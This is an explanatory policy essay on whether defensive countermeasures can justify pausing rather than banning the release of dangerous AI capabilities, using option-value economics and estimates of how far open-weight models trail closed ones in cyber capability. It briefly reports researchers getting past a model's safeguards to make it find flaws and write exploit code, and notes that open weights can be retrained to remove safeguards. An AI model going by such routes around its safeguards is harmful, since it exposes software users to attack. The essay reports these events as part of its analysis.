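# Can defensive technologies undo the release of a dangerous capability? Judging the case for a ban, a pause or release

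## What it means to reverse a release

Some technologies, such as AI systems that find software flaws automatically and laboratory methods for altering viruses, give people the power to do serious harm as well as a good deal of good. Developers and governments have to decide whether to let these technologies spread. People who favor holding them back often argue that a developer can publish a private technology later but cannot take back a published one. The usual reply is that societies adapt after a danger spreads by developing vaccines, repairing software and changing laws, which removes some of the harm. Whether a government should ban a technology permanently, pause it or allow its release depends partly on how much of the harm these responses remove and how quickly.

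### Capability, release, ban and pause

A *capability* is the power to do a certain thing, such as finding software flaws automatically. An AI model may share that capability with other models or with a team of skilled engineers. *Release* is the step after which people outside the developer's control can use a capability. A company releases a capability when it sells access to a model through a website or posts the model's files for anyone to download. Release can also be unintentional. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

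A *ban* is a prohibition that stays in force until someone decides to lift it. A *pause* is a prohibition that ends on a set date, or when a stated condition is met, unless someone renews it. The two can look identical on the day they begin, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, recently imposed a small pause on itself. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's chief executive rejects a halt to AI development as a whole. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". A ban or pause on releasing one capability is much narrower, and it could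 be right even if Amodei is correct about AI development as a whole.

### Why people call a release irreversible

A capability can exist in files, in published knowledge and in trained people. Files are the clearest case. An AI model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets the public download the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them on servers and only answers requests. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but users who already have them can pass them on. Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users' computers send the data to one another, with no central server to shut down.

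Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a closed model can be opened later, but "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". Their view carries some weight because part of the team works at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large models itself and so has a stake in openness. They add that the developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. Anyone with the skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and one altered copy can then reach a great many users.

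A release does not necessarily give everyone the capability equally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting platforms still significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones will find a copy. The largest models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the risk from these models.

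Published knowledge spreads much as files do. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on how states acquire nuclear skills, takes the terms *explicit* and *tacit* knowledge from the researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down and perhaps cannot.

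Calling a release "irreversible" is too strong when the capability depends on tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of nuclear programs and the recollections of weapons designers. It argues that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone starting again would face something closer to reinvention. The Manhattan Project's physicists had underrated this kind of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. A ban on practicing a skill can therefore undo some of its spread if the ban outlasts the careers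 of the people who have the skill, but few pauses would last that long.

Model weights fit badly into the division between tacit and explicit knowledge. Nobody can put everything they encode into words, so the skill in them resembles tacit knowledge, but the file can be copied perfectly. Unlike a weapons designer, who eventually retires, a downloaded model will do in ten years whatever it does today, given a computer to run it on.

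### Recall, neutralization and repair

People use "reversing a release" to mean at least three things. *Recall* takes the capability back from those who have it. *Neutralization* lets them keep it but makes it less useful for harm, as when a software company fixes the flaw that an attacker meant to use. *Repair* remedies what it can after the damage is done, for example by restoring services or compensating victims.

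An episode from the summer of 2026 shows when recall can work. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

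The US government responded with export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The recall took one evening, and Kahn (2026) had reported it in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* by half past midnight.

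The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew all the controls, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and on July 1 Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Although the controls lasted only 18 days, they worked as a ban in the sense that they ended because an official made a new decision to end them.

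All of this depended on the weights staying on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners, which could refuse any request to use the models. If Anthropic had instead posted the weights for download on June 9, users would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived, and the order could have done little more than stop further downloads from the official source. The new classifier would also have been of little help, because someone running the model on their own machine can leave it out. Hosts of closed models can push a fix to every user at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will install theirs.

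Legal powers have the same limit. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can comply fully and still be unable to reach the copies on other people's disks.

Even the successful recall took back less than it might seem, because recalling a model removes a capability only if nobody else has it. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, since it was arguing that the order was a mistake, but the general point about recalls holds regardless. The tests also covered only what the Amazon technique had brought out. By the company's own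 account, Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and most of its users did lose that stronger capability for some weeks.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Once copies are out, only neutralization and repair remain. Bernardi and colleagues offer the most usable scheme for thinking about them, tracing harm from AI along a chain from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to wider impact. Measures aimed at development or diffusion, such as bans, pauses and recalls, change which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call measures further down the chain adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". The climate debate has a similar split between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

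Adaptation can act at three points. One of the team's cases, in which a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, illustrates all three.

- *Avoid*: governments agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, so that fewer groups try.
- *Defend*: operators use AI to find and patch the flaws in their own systems, so that more of the attempts fail.
- *Remedy*: hospitals keep backup power, so that an attack that does succeed costs fewer lives.

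Avoidance and defense neutralize the capability, while remedy repairs the harm it causes. How much remedy can repair depends on the harm. It cannot compensate people who have died, but Bernardi and colleagues observe that compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI could in principle exceed their old income.

The case for adaptation rests partly on the claim that control at the source weakens over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, more groups can build a given capability even if its first developer never releases it, so a ban has to reach a growing number of actors to remain effective. But adaptation can also be slow. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce British pedestrian deaths, but societies took decades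 to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

The scheme is a way of finding measures and includes no claims about how well any particular one works. The evidence on that is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Researchers have begun to ask how resilience could be measured. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) first defines the outcome of interest and the capacities thought to influence it, then turns to designing a measurement.

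A decision-maker still needs at least a rough number. A *countermeasure* is anything that reduces the harm a released capability can do without taking the capability back. *Coverage* is the share of expected harm that countermeasures remove once they are in use, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Residual harm* is the harm that remains, including any done before the countermeasures arrived.

Residual harm depends on when countermeasures arrive as well as on how much harm they prevent. For example, a capability might do 100 units of harm a year for five years, and countermeasures with a coverage of 0.8 would prevent 80% of that harm once in place. If they are ready on the day of release, 100 of the 500 units remain. If the same countermeasures arrive two years late, the first two years bring 200 units of harm and the other three bring 60, so residual harm is 260 units, more than half of the original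 total.

### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists have long studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley for a dam. Waiting a year may reveal something about the valley that would change the decision, and that chance has value beyond the use people make of the valley in the meantime. Economists call this extra value of delay the *quasi-option value*. Delaying a release can have it too, because developers and governments may learn how dangerous the capability is and how well the countermeasures perform. But this requires that someone does the learning and that the decision can still change in response. The value also shrinks as reversal gets easier. If countermeasures could cancel all the harm at once and at no cost, a mistaken release would hardly matter, and the chance to learn more would be little reason to wait.

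Whether countermeasures can come close to that depends on the *offense-defense balance*, or how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. If $100,000 of defense cancels $1 million of attack, defenders can maintain coverage even against determined opponents. If canceling the same attack takes $10 million, coverage will tend to fall as attackers spend more. Bernardi and colleagues think defenders could use the lag between the newest AI systems and those available to everyone, since whoever has the newest ones could fix flaws before others learn to exploit them. This depends on how long the lag lasts, and the offense-defense balance for AI in general remains uncertain.

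Much of the argument for a permanent ban rests on irreversibility, since a ban that never expires seems proportionate to a mistake that can never be undone. Countermeasures weaken that argument to the extent that they undo the mistake's effects. A pause might then give defenders the time they need without permanently giving up the capability's benefits, which can include better defense. But a pause can end before the countermeasures are ready, and against some capabilities they may never be good enough. The choice between a permanent ban and a pause therefore depends partly on how much of the harm defenses can prevent or reverse, and how soon.

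## Calculating when a pause beats a ban

The idea of quasi-option value goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examines the choice between preserving and developing natural land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considers a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest.

Planners often handle uncertainty by using the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forest may turn out to be either very valuable or hardly missed. A planner who uses its average value may build on the land today, while one who waits to find out will build only if the forest is hardly missed. Henry proved that planners who use averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

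Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain how to measure what the averaging planner overlooks. They define quasi-option value as the value of waiting when the planner will learn the truth before choosing again, minus its value when the planner will learn nothing. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore information. The net benefit of waiting can be negative, however, because waiting also gives up what the project would have earned in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann were correcting the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused the two quantities. Arrow and Fisher had already warned in 1974 that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

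### Countermeasures as a right to sell back

Businesses face a similar problem when they build a factory they may later regret. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that quasi-option value equals the value of an option to postpone an investment. This makes the business literature useful for thinking about countermeasures, because it covers partly reversible choices.

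Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, model a firm that buys equipment now and may resell it later at a loss. The right to resell is a *put option* (a right to sell at a price fixed in advance), and it makes the firm more willing to invest because a mistake costs less. But buying now also gives up a *call option*, the right to buy the same equipment later, which makes the firm less willing to invest. A firm that can never buy later gains nothing by waiting, however hard the equipment is to resell, so irreversibility alone is no reason to hold back.

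Countermeasures work somewhat like the right to resell an asset. They reduce the harm from a mistaken release, so they strengthen the case for releasing. A pause preserves the government's option to allow release later, which is a call option, whereas a ban that nobody will ever lift eliminates it.

Coverage differs from resale because it removes a percentage of the harm instead of capping the loss. A resale price limits how much a firm can lose. Abel and colleagues show that making very bad news even worse doesn't change the firm's decision, since it would sell either way. With coverage of 0.9, a harm of 50 shrinks to 5, but a harm of 500 shrinks only to 50. How bad the worst case could be therefore still matters a great deal, even with good defenses.

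### A model with two periods

Suppose a government must decide what to do about a capability now, and can decide again one period later. Release earns a benefit B in each period. With probability p the capability is dangerous, and then it also does harm H in each period. Countermeasures with coverage r remove part of that harm and leave (1 − r)H. Nobody can take the capability back after release. The expected value of release in any one period is therefore

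B − p(1 − r)H

and the value of releasing now is the sum of this over both periods, using whatever coverage is in place in each.

A ban earns 0. A pause earns nothing in the first period, but by the end of it the government knows whether the capability is dangerous. If the capability is safe, release follows. If it is dangerous, the government should extend the pause, but the pause may end anyway because a legislature fails to vote in time or the industry wins the argument. The chance of this is the lapse probability, λ. The pause is then worth

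(1 − λ)(1 − p)B + λ[B − p(1 − r)H]

where r is the coverage in the second period. The first part is the case in which the pause works as intended and only a safe capability gets out. The second part is the case in which release follows whatever the government has learned. The formula holds as long as a capability known to be dangerous does more harm than good even with countermeasures, so that (1 − r)H is larger than B.

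As an example, let B = 1, H = 50, p = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. The capability is probably safe, but if it is dangerous, it does 50 times as much harm as good. These numbers do not describe any real capability.

| Coverage | Release now | Pause | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in either period | −8 | −0.08 | 0 | Ban |
| 0.5 after the pause, none before | −5.5 | 0.42 | 0 | Pause |
| 0.9 from the start | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0 | Release |

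Without defenses, release brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 5 per period, for a loss of 4 per period and 8 in total. The pause has an 80% chance of holding and, if it holds, a 90% chance of revealing a safe capability worth 1, which contributes 0.72. It also has a 20% chance of lapsing into a release that loses 4 on average, which subtracts 0.8. The pause is therefore worth -0.08, far better than release but slightly worse than the ban's value of 0.

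In the second row, defenders use the pause to build countermeasures that remove half the harm. The average loss from a lapse falls from 4 to 1.5, so the pause becomes worthwhile. Immediate release is still a very bad idea because there is no protection during the first period.

In the last row, the defenses are in place on the day of release and remove 90% of the harm. Release yields an expected 0.5 per period. The pause still avoids most of the danger, but it gives up the first period's gain, and that loss outweighs the benefit of waiting.

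The ban wins in the first row, but the pause would win if coverage after the pause were above 0.08. Fairly weak defenses can therefore make a pause better than a ban, while the case for immediate release needs very strong ones.

### How likely a lapse must be before the ban wins

Rearranging the formula shows where the pause's losses come from. The pause is worth

(1 − p)B − λp[(1 − r)H − B]

The first term is what the government expects to gain from releasing a safe capability after the pause. The second is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous one by mistake. A lapse does no damage if the capability is safe, since the government would have allowed its release anyway.

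The pause and the ban are equally good when the two terms cancel. Solving for λ gives the highest lapse probability at which a pause is still worth choosing:

λ* = (1 − p)B / (p[(1 − r)H − B])

With the numbers in the example, this becomes 0.9/(5(1 − r) − 0.1), where r is coverage. Someone who expects no useful defenses (r = 0) should prefer the ban if the pause has more than an 18% chance of lapsing. Someone who expects defenses to remove half the harm (r = 0.5) can accept a chance of up to 37.5%. At coverage of 0.8 the threshold reaches 100%, so even a pause that is certain to lapse is no worse than a ban, because the expected harm from release has fallen to 1 per period, which equals the benefit.

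If a government can renew a pause without expense or effort and with no risk of a lapse, the pause is never worse than a ban. With λ at 0, the harm drops out of the formula, and the pause is worth 0.9 however large H is. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of firms deciding whether to adopt AI, reaches the equivalent result that "costless waiting weakly dominates permanent inaction". Tewari, who works at an investment firm, adds that the burden of staying ready could make it better to do nothing. For a government, that burden would include testing during the pause and the political effort of each renewal. In the example, it would have to exceed 0.9 before the ban became better than a pause that could not lapse.

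Real pauses can lapse, and the risk grows each time the government has to renew them. A 5% chance of lapsing at each renewal adds up to about 23% over five renewals, which is too high a risk for the undefended capability. People who propose a pause while defenders catch up should therefore say roughly how many renewals that will take.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If H were 500, the tolerable lapse probability without defenses would drop from 18% to less than 2%. Coverage of 0.9 would bring it back to 18%. For catastrophic harms, then, a ban may be the better choice even with strong coverage, unless the pause is very secure.

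### When defenses justify release

Release needs higher coverage to be justified than the pause does. If coverage is the same in both periods, release is better than a ban once coverage passes 0.8, but better than the pause only above 0.88. Between those two figures, pausing to find out more is the best of the three options.

The example also illustrates Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between quasi-option value and the net benefit of waiting. With coverage of 0.9 from the start and a pause that cannot lapse, a government that waited without learning anything would then release the capability and expect a benefit of 0.5. If it learned the truth while waiting, it would release only a safe capability and expect 0.9. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.4. But waiting gives up an expected benefit of 0.5 in the first period, so releasing now is better by 0.1. Without defenses, a mistake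 would do more harm, and the quasi-option value would be 0.9.

The timing of defenses can change the answer. If coverage of 0.9 arrives one period after release, release loses 4 in the first period and earns 0.5 in the second, for a total of −3.5. The pause is still worth 0.82. A developer who argues that good defenses are coming is therefore giving a reason to prefer a pause to both a ban and immediate release, since only defenses that people already use can support releasing now.

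A government is also unlikely to know the coverage exactly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when damages are uncertain, any chance that they are large makes a longer delay optimal, even if the expected damages are small. Even when the average estimate of coverage is respectable, there may be a real chance that the defenses hardly work. Defenders can use a pause to test them, a benefit that the two-period model leaves out.

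### When the ban fails

The calculations so far assume that the ban always holds, but legislatures repeal bans, courts strike them down, and developers in other countries may release the same capability anyway. If a ban collapses before anyone has learned whether the capability is safe, the result is the same as a blind release in the second period, which loses 4 in the undefended example. A 2% chance of collapse therefore lowers the ban's value to −0.08, the same as a pause with a 20% chance of lapsing. Comparing a pause that can lapse with a ban that never fails will usually favor the ban, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of how likely each is to fail.

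The comparison so far also undervalues the ban, because officials can lift a real ban if they learn that the capability is safe. If they were certain to lift it in that case, the ban would be worth 0.9, the same as a pause that cannot lapse. If they had an even chance of lifting it, the ban would be worth 0.45, and an undefended pause would need a lapse probability below about 9% to do better.

A neglected ban keeps a safe capability off the market, while a neglected pause allows a dangerous one to be released. In the undefended example, the expected loss is 0.9 from the neglected ban and 4.9 from the neglected pause, which is a good reason to choose a ban when institutions are slow and defenses are poor. The losses are equal at coverage of 0.8, and above that the neglected ban is worse.

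### What a pause can teach

The assumption that a pause reveals the whole truth in one period favors pausing. Acemoglu and Lensman assume much slower learning. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, which improves faster but may prove to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society learns as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming.

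Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if there is going to be one, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. The damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output. The best policy then spreads adoption over about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the technology's power to do damage grows along with its usefulness. This holds when the damage exceeds the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Good countermeasures could in principle bring the damage below the output, although in the two-period example this would take coverage of 0.98.

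Their assumptions imply that people would learn very little by merely waiting for as long as most pauses last. Two quiet years would lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to about 18%, and 20 quiet years to about 8%. Learning much from a short pause therefore requires active testing.

Tests can also miss real dangers. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives a condition for when a clean result should change the decision. Under that condition, a clean result in the undefended example justifies release only if the testing would catch a real danger at least 82% of the time. Coverage of 0.5 lowers this requirement to about 63%. Defenses and testing can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a government that doubts its tests has more reason to invest in countermeasures.

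If the government learns nothing during the pause, the middle row of the table changes. The government reaches the second period with the same 10% risk as before, and with coverage of only 0.5 it should still refuse to release. The pause then has no possible benefit to offset the chance of a lapse, so its value falls from 0.42 to −0.3 and the ban is better. Without learning, waiting for defenses can justify a pause only if coverage rises above 0.8, the point at which release is worthwhile on average.

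### Dangers that appear only in use

Gans's main objection to delay is that some dangers may not show up in any test. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, whose costs depend on how millions of people respond to a technology. Gans therefore assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. If people can abandon it once the harm appears, this is a reason to adopt faster. If they cannot, an optimist should adopt more slowly to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology, while a pessimist who would otherwise never adopt may want to adopt a little to learn about the harm.

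The argument is sound, but it does not justify an early release in the undefended example. Even if a full release revealed within one period whether the capability was dangerous, and the developer could then recall every copy, the release would lose 4 on average in the first period, and the knowledge gained would be worth only 0.9 in the second. An early release would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were below about 4%, or if countermeasures removed more than 62% of the harm from the start. These figures assume a perfect recall, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

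A limited trial may do better. Fisher and Hanemann point out that when people can learn only by acting, the choice depends on how much action it takes to learn. If one exploratory well shows whether there is oil, nobody needs to develop the whole field. Suppose a trial among a small share of users would reveal whether a capability is dangerous, and that harm is proportional to the number of users. In the undefended example, the trial is worth running if it reaches less than about 22% of users and the developer can end it. If the developer cannot end it, the limit is about 10%, because those users would keep the capability for the second period even if it proved dangerous.

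Under Gans's own assumption, a trial that reaches 10% of users has only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, so finding no harm would be very weak evidence of safety. The trial would have to reach about 82% of users before finding no harm justified full release, and by then the harm from a dangerous capability would far outweigh the value of finding out. Small trials can detect dangers that appear early and clearly, but they are little help with those that emerge only at scale.

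Harm may also not rise in proportion to the number of users. A trial with a thousand carefully chosen companies is much safer than you would expect from its size, but a single determined attacker among the users could make a trial much more dangerous. Developers can choose and remove users only when they keep a model on their own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Acemoglu and Lensman favor restrictions that differ by use. Their version of a *regulatory sandbox* would let low-risk sectors adopt a technology freely but keep it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. A government could similarly allow some customers and uses of hosted AI models while pausing others. The low-risk uses would provide some of the benefit lost in a general pause, and they might reveal some dangers, though perhaps not the ones that matter in the restricted sectors.

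The developer of an AI system that finds software flaws can measure before release how many flaws the system finds in a set of test programs. It is much harder to measure in advance how many attackers will adopt the system and whether software companies can repair the flaws quickly enough. A pause could settle the first question within months but leave the other two largely open.

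## Estimating how long defenders have before a capability spreads

Defenders often get some warning before a dangerous AI capability spreads, because a few companies with very large budgets tend to develop it first. The *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. If countermeasures take longer than that, attackers will have the capability while their targets are still unprotected.

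### Why the buffer runs out

The term comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that nobody can reliably prevent them today, but she thinks the plan would fail.

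Her argument starts with the cost of training. The best model in the world costs more to train every year, but matching any particular level of performance costs less. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few companies able to build the largest computing clusters. Preventing misuse, however, means dealing with a fixed level of capability, because someone who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and more people can afford that model every year.

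Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, controls on a given level of AI capability would become more invasive and less effective as the number of people and machines to monitor grew. She concludes that governments should use the delay before wide access to prepare. They can lengthen the delay somewhat by holding back open releases, and they can start preparing as soon as tests allow a clear forecast that a capability is coming.

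Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the falling cost with a simple model. A developer spends an amount i on computing. The function f_h gives the number of operations that this money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations yield. Performance is then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better training methods raise f_a. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*.

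Their figures allow a rough estimate of how fast access widens. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. That roughly fits their example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after just over three and a half years.

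The real buffer is usually much shorter, because most people can wait for one well-funded developer to publish the weights of a comparable model instead of training their own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### When a head start helps defenders

The performance effect helps defenders because the largest developers also benefit from better chips and methods, and so will usually reach a dangerous capability before anyone else. They can then warn others, and defenders may be able to use the stronger models against attackers who have weaker ones.

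The leading developer's advantage shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, a bigger budget barely improved accuracy, and smaller developers could catch up. The leader can still run more copies of its model, but that may not be enough in fields where attack is much easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology is one such field, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped create.

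Defenders also can't use a head start they don't know they have. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, when the head start is already over. Even a developer that discovers a capability early may have little commercial reason to build defenses for everyone else, so governments may have to pay for them.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could arrive before defenders are ready if operators of critical infrastructure are very slow to change their security practices. She excludes the danger of people losing control of AI systems from her argument. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools,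 but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. Such a system could also be dangerous at the frontier, before it had spread.

### Measuring the gap between closed and open models

The usual way to estimate how long defenders have is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did equally well, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

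Kimi's weights had come out on November 4, 64 days after the first public closed model at that level. The other 29 days of the gap passed after the release, so 64 days is the better estimate of the buffer defenders had. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but this extra time helps defenders only if the companies warn them.

The research group Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026). In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

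The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it was four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. In 2025 the institute measured a gap of six to ten months.

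CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's general abilities matched those of a closed model released six months earlier, while its cyber abilities matched those of one released only four months earlier. So the difference between Raschka's three months and Epoch's six to seven doesn't show that cyber capabilities spread more slowly than others.

The estimated gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably measure general ability better, and some published gaps may be too short. Defenders should not count on the extra time, though, because an attacker needs only the particular skill that the attack requires.

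It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average overall gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four months for early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds a gap of about 4.4 months. On that measure, open models are improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla favors open-source AI, but its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch's.

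Once open models catch up, cost is unlikely to limit their use for long. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28.

### Comparing the buffer with the defender's delay

A six-month buffer is a reasonable working figure for cybersecurity, although four months would be safer for planning. Either is enough only if, after a warning, defenders can recognize the danger, persuade the people who have to act, build the defense and get it into use within that time. A patch that takes a week to write can take many months to deploy if users are slow to install it.

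The *exposure window* is the time from when an attack becomes possible until the defense is in place. If the warning comes as soon as the capability appears, the window is the defender's delay minus the buffer, or zero if the defense is ready before an attack is possible. A warning that comes two months late adds two months to the delay.

The results below are for the earlier example of 100 units of harm a year for five years, with coverage of 0.8 and a six-month buffer.

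| Delay from warning to deployment | Exposure window | Residual harm (of 500 units) | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100 | 80% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 140 | 72% |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 460 | 8% |

The defense that takes two months is ready four months before the capability spreads, so a longer buffer would not make it more effective. A pause might still be useful for learning about the danger.

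The case for a pause is strongest with the one-year defense. Another six months would close the exposure window and prevent 40 units of harm, and the government would know roughly when the pause could end.

A six-month pause would also prevent 40 units with the five-year defense, but it would leave four years of exposure. Covering those years would take eight renewals. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, the pause has about a 34% chance of lapsing before the defense arrives. A ban looks much better in this case, if the government can enforce it for that long.

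The table is based on a steady rate of harm. If attackers caused half the harm in the first six months, before most of their targets had adapted, the one-year defense would remove only 40% of the harm instead of 72%. The two-month defense would still remove 80%.

A pause lengthens the buffer only if it binds the developers who would otherwise spread the capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. Just over four months later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it too could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Z.AI was also worried about the model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*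 (2026), Z.AI delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That delay would help defenders little if their defense takes a year.

### Signs that the buffer is shorter than it looks

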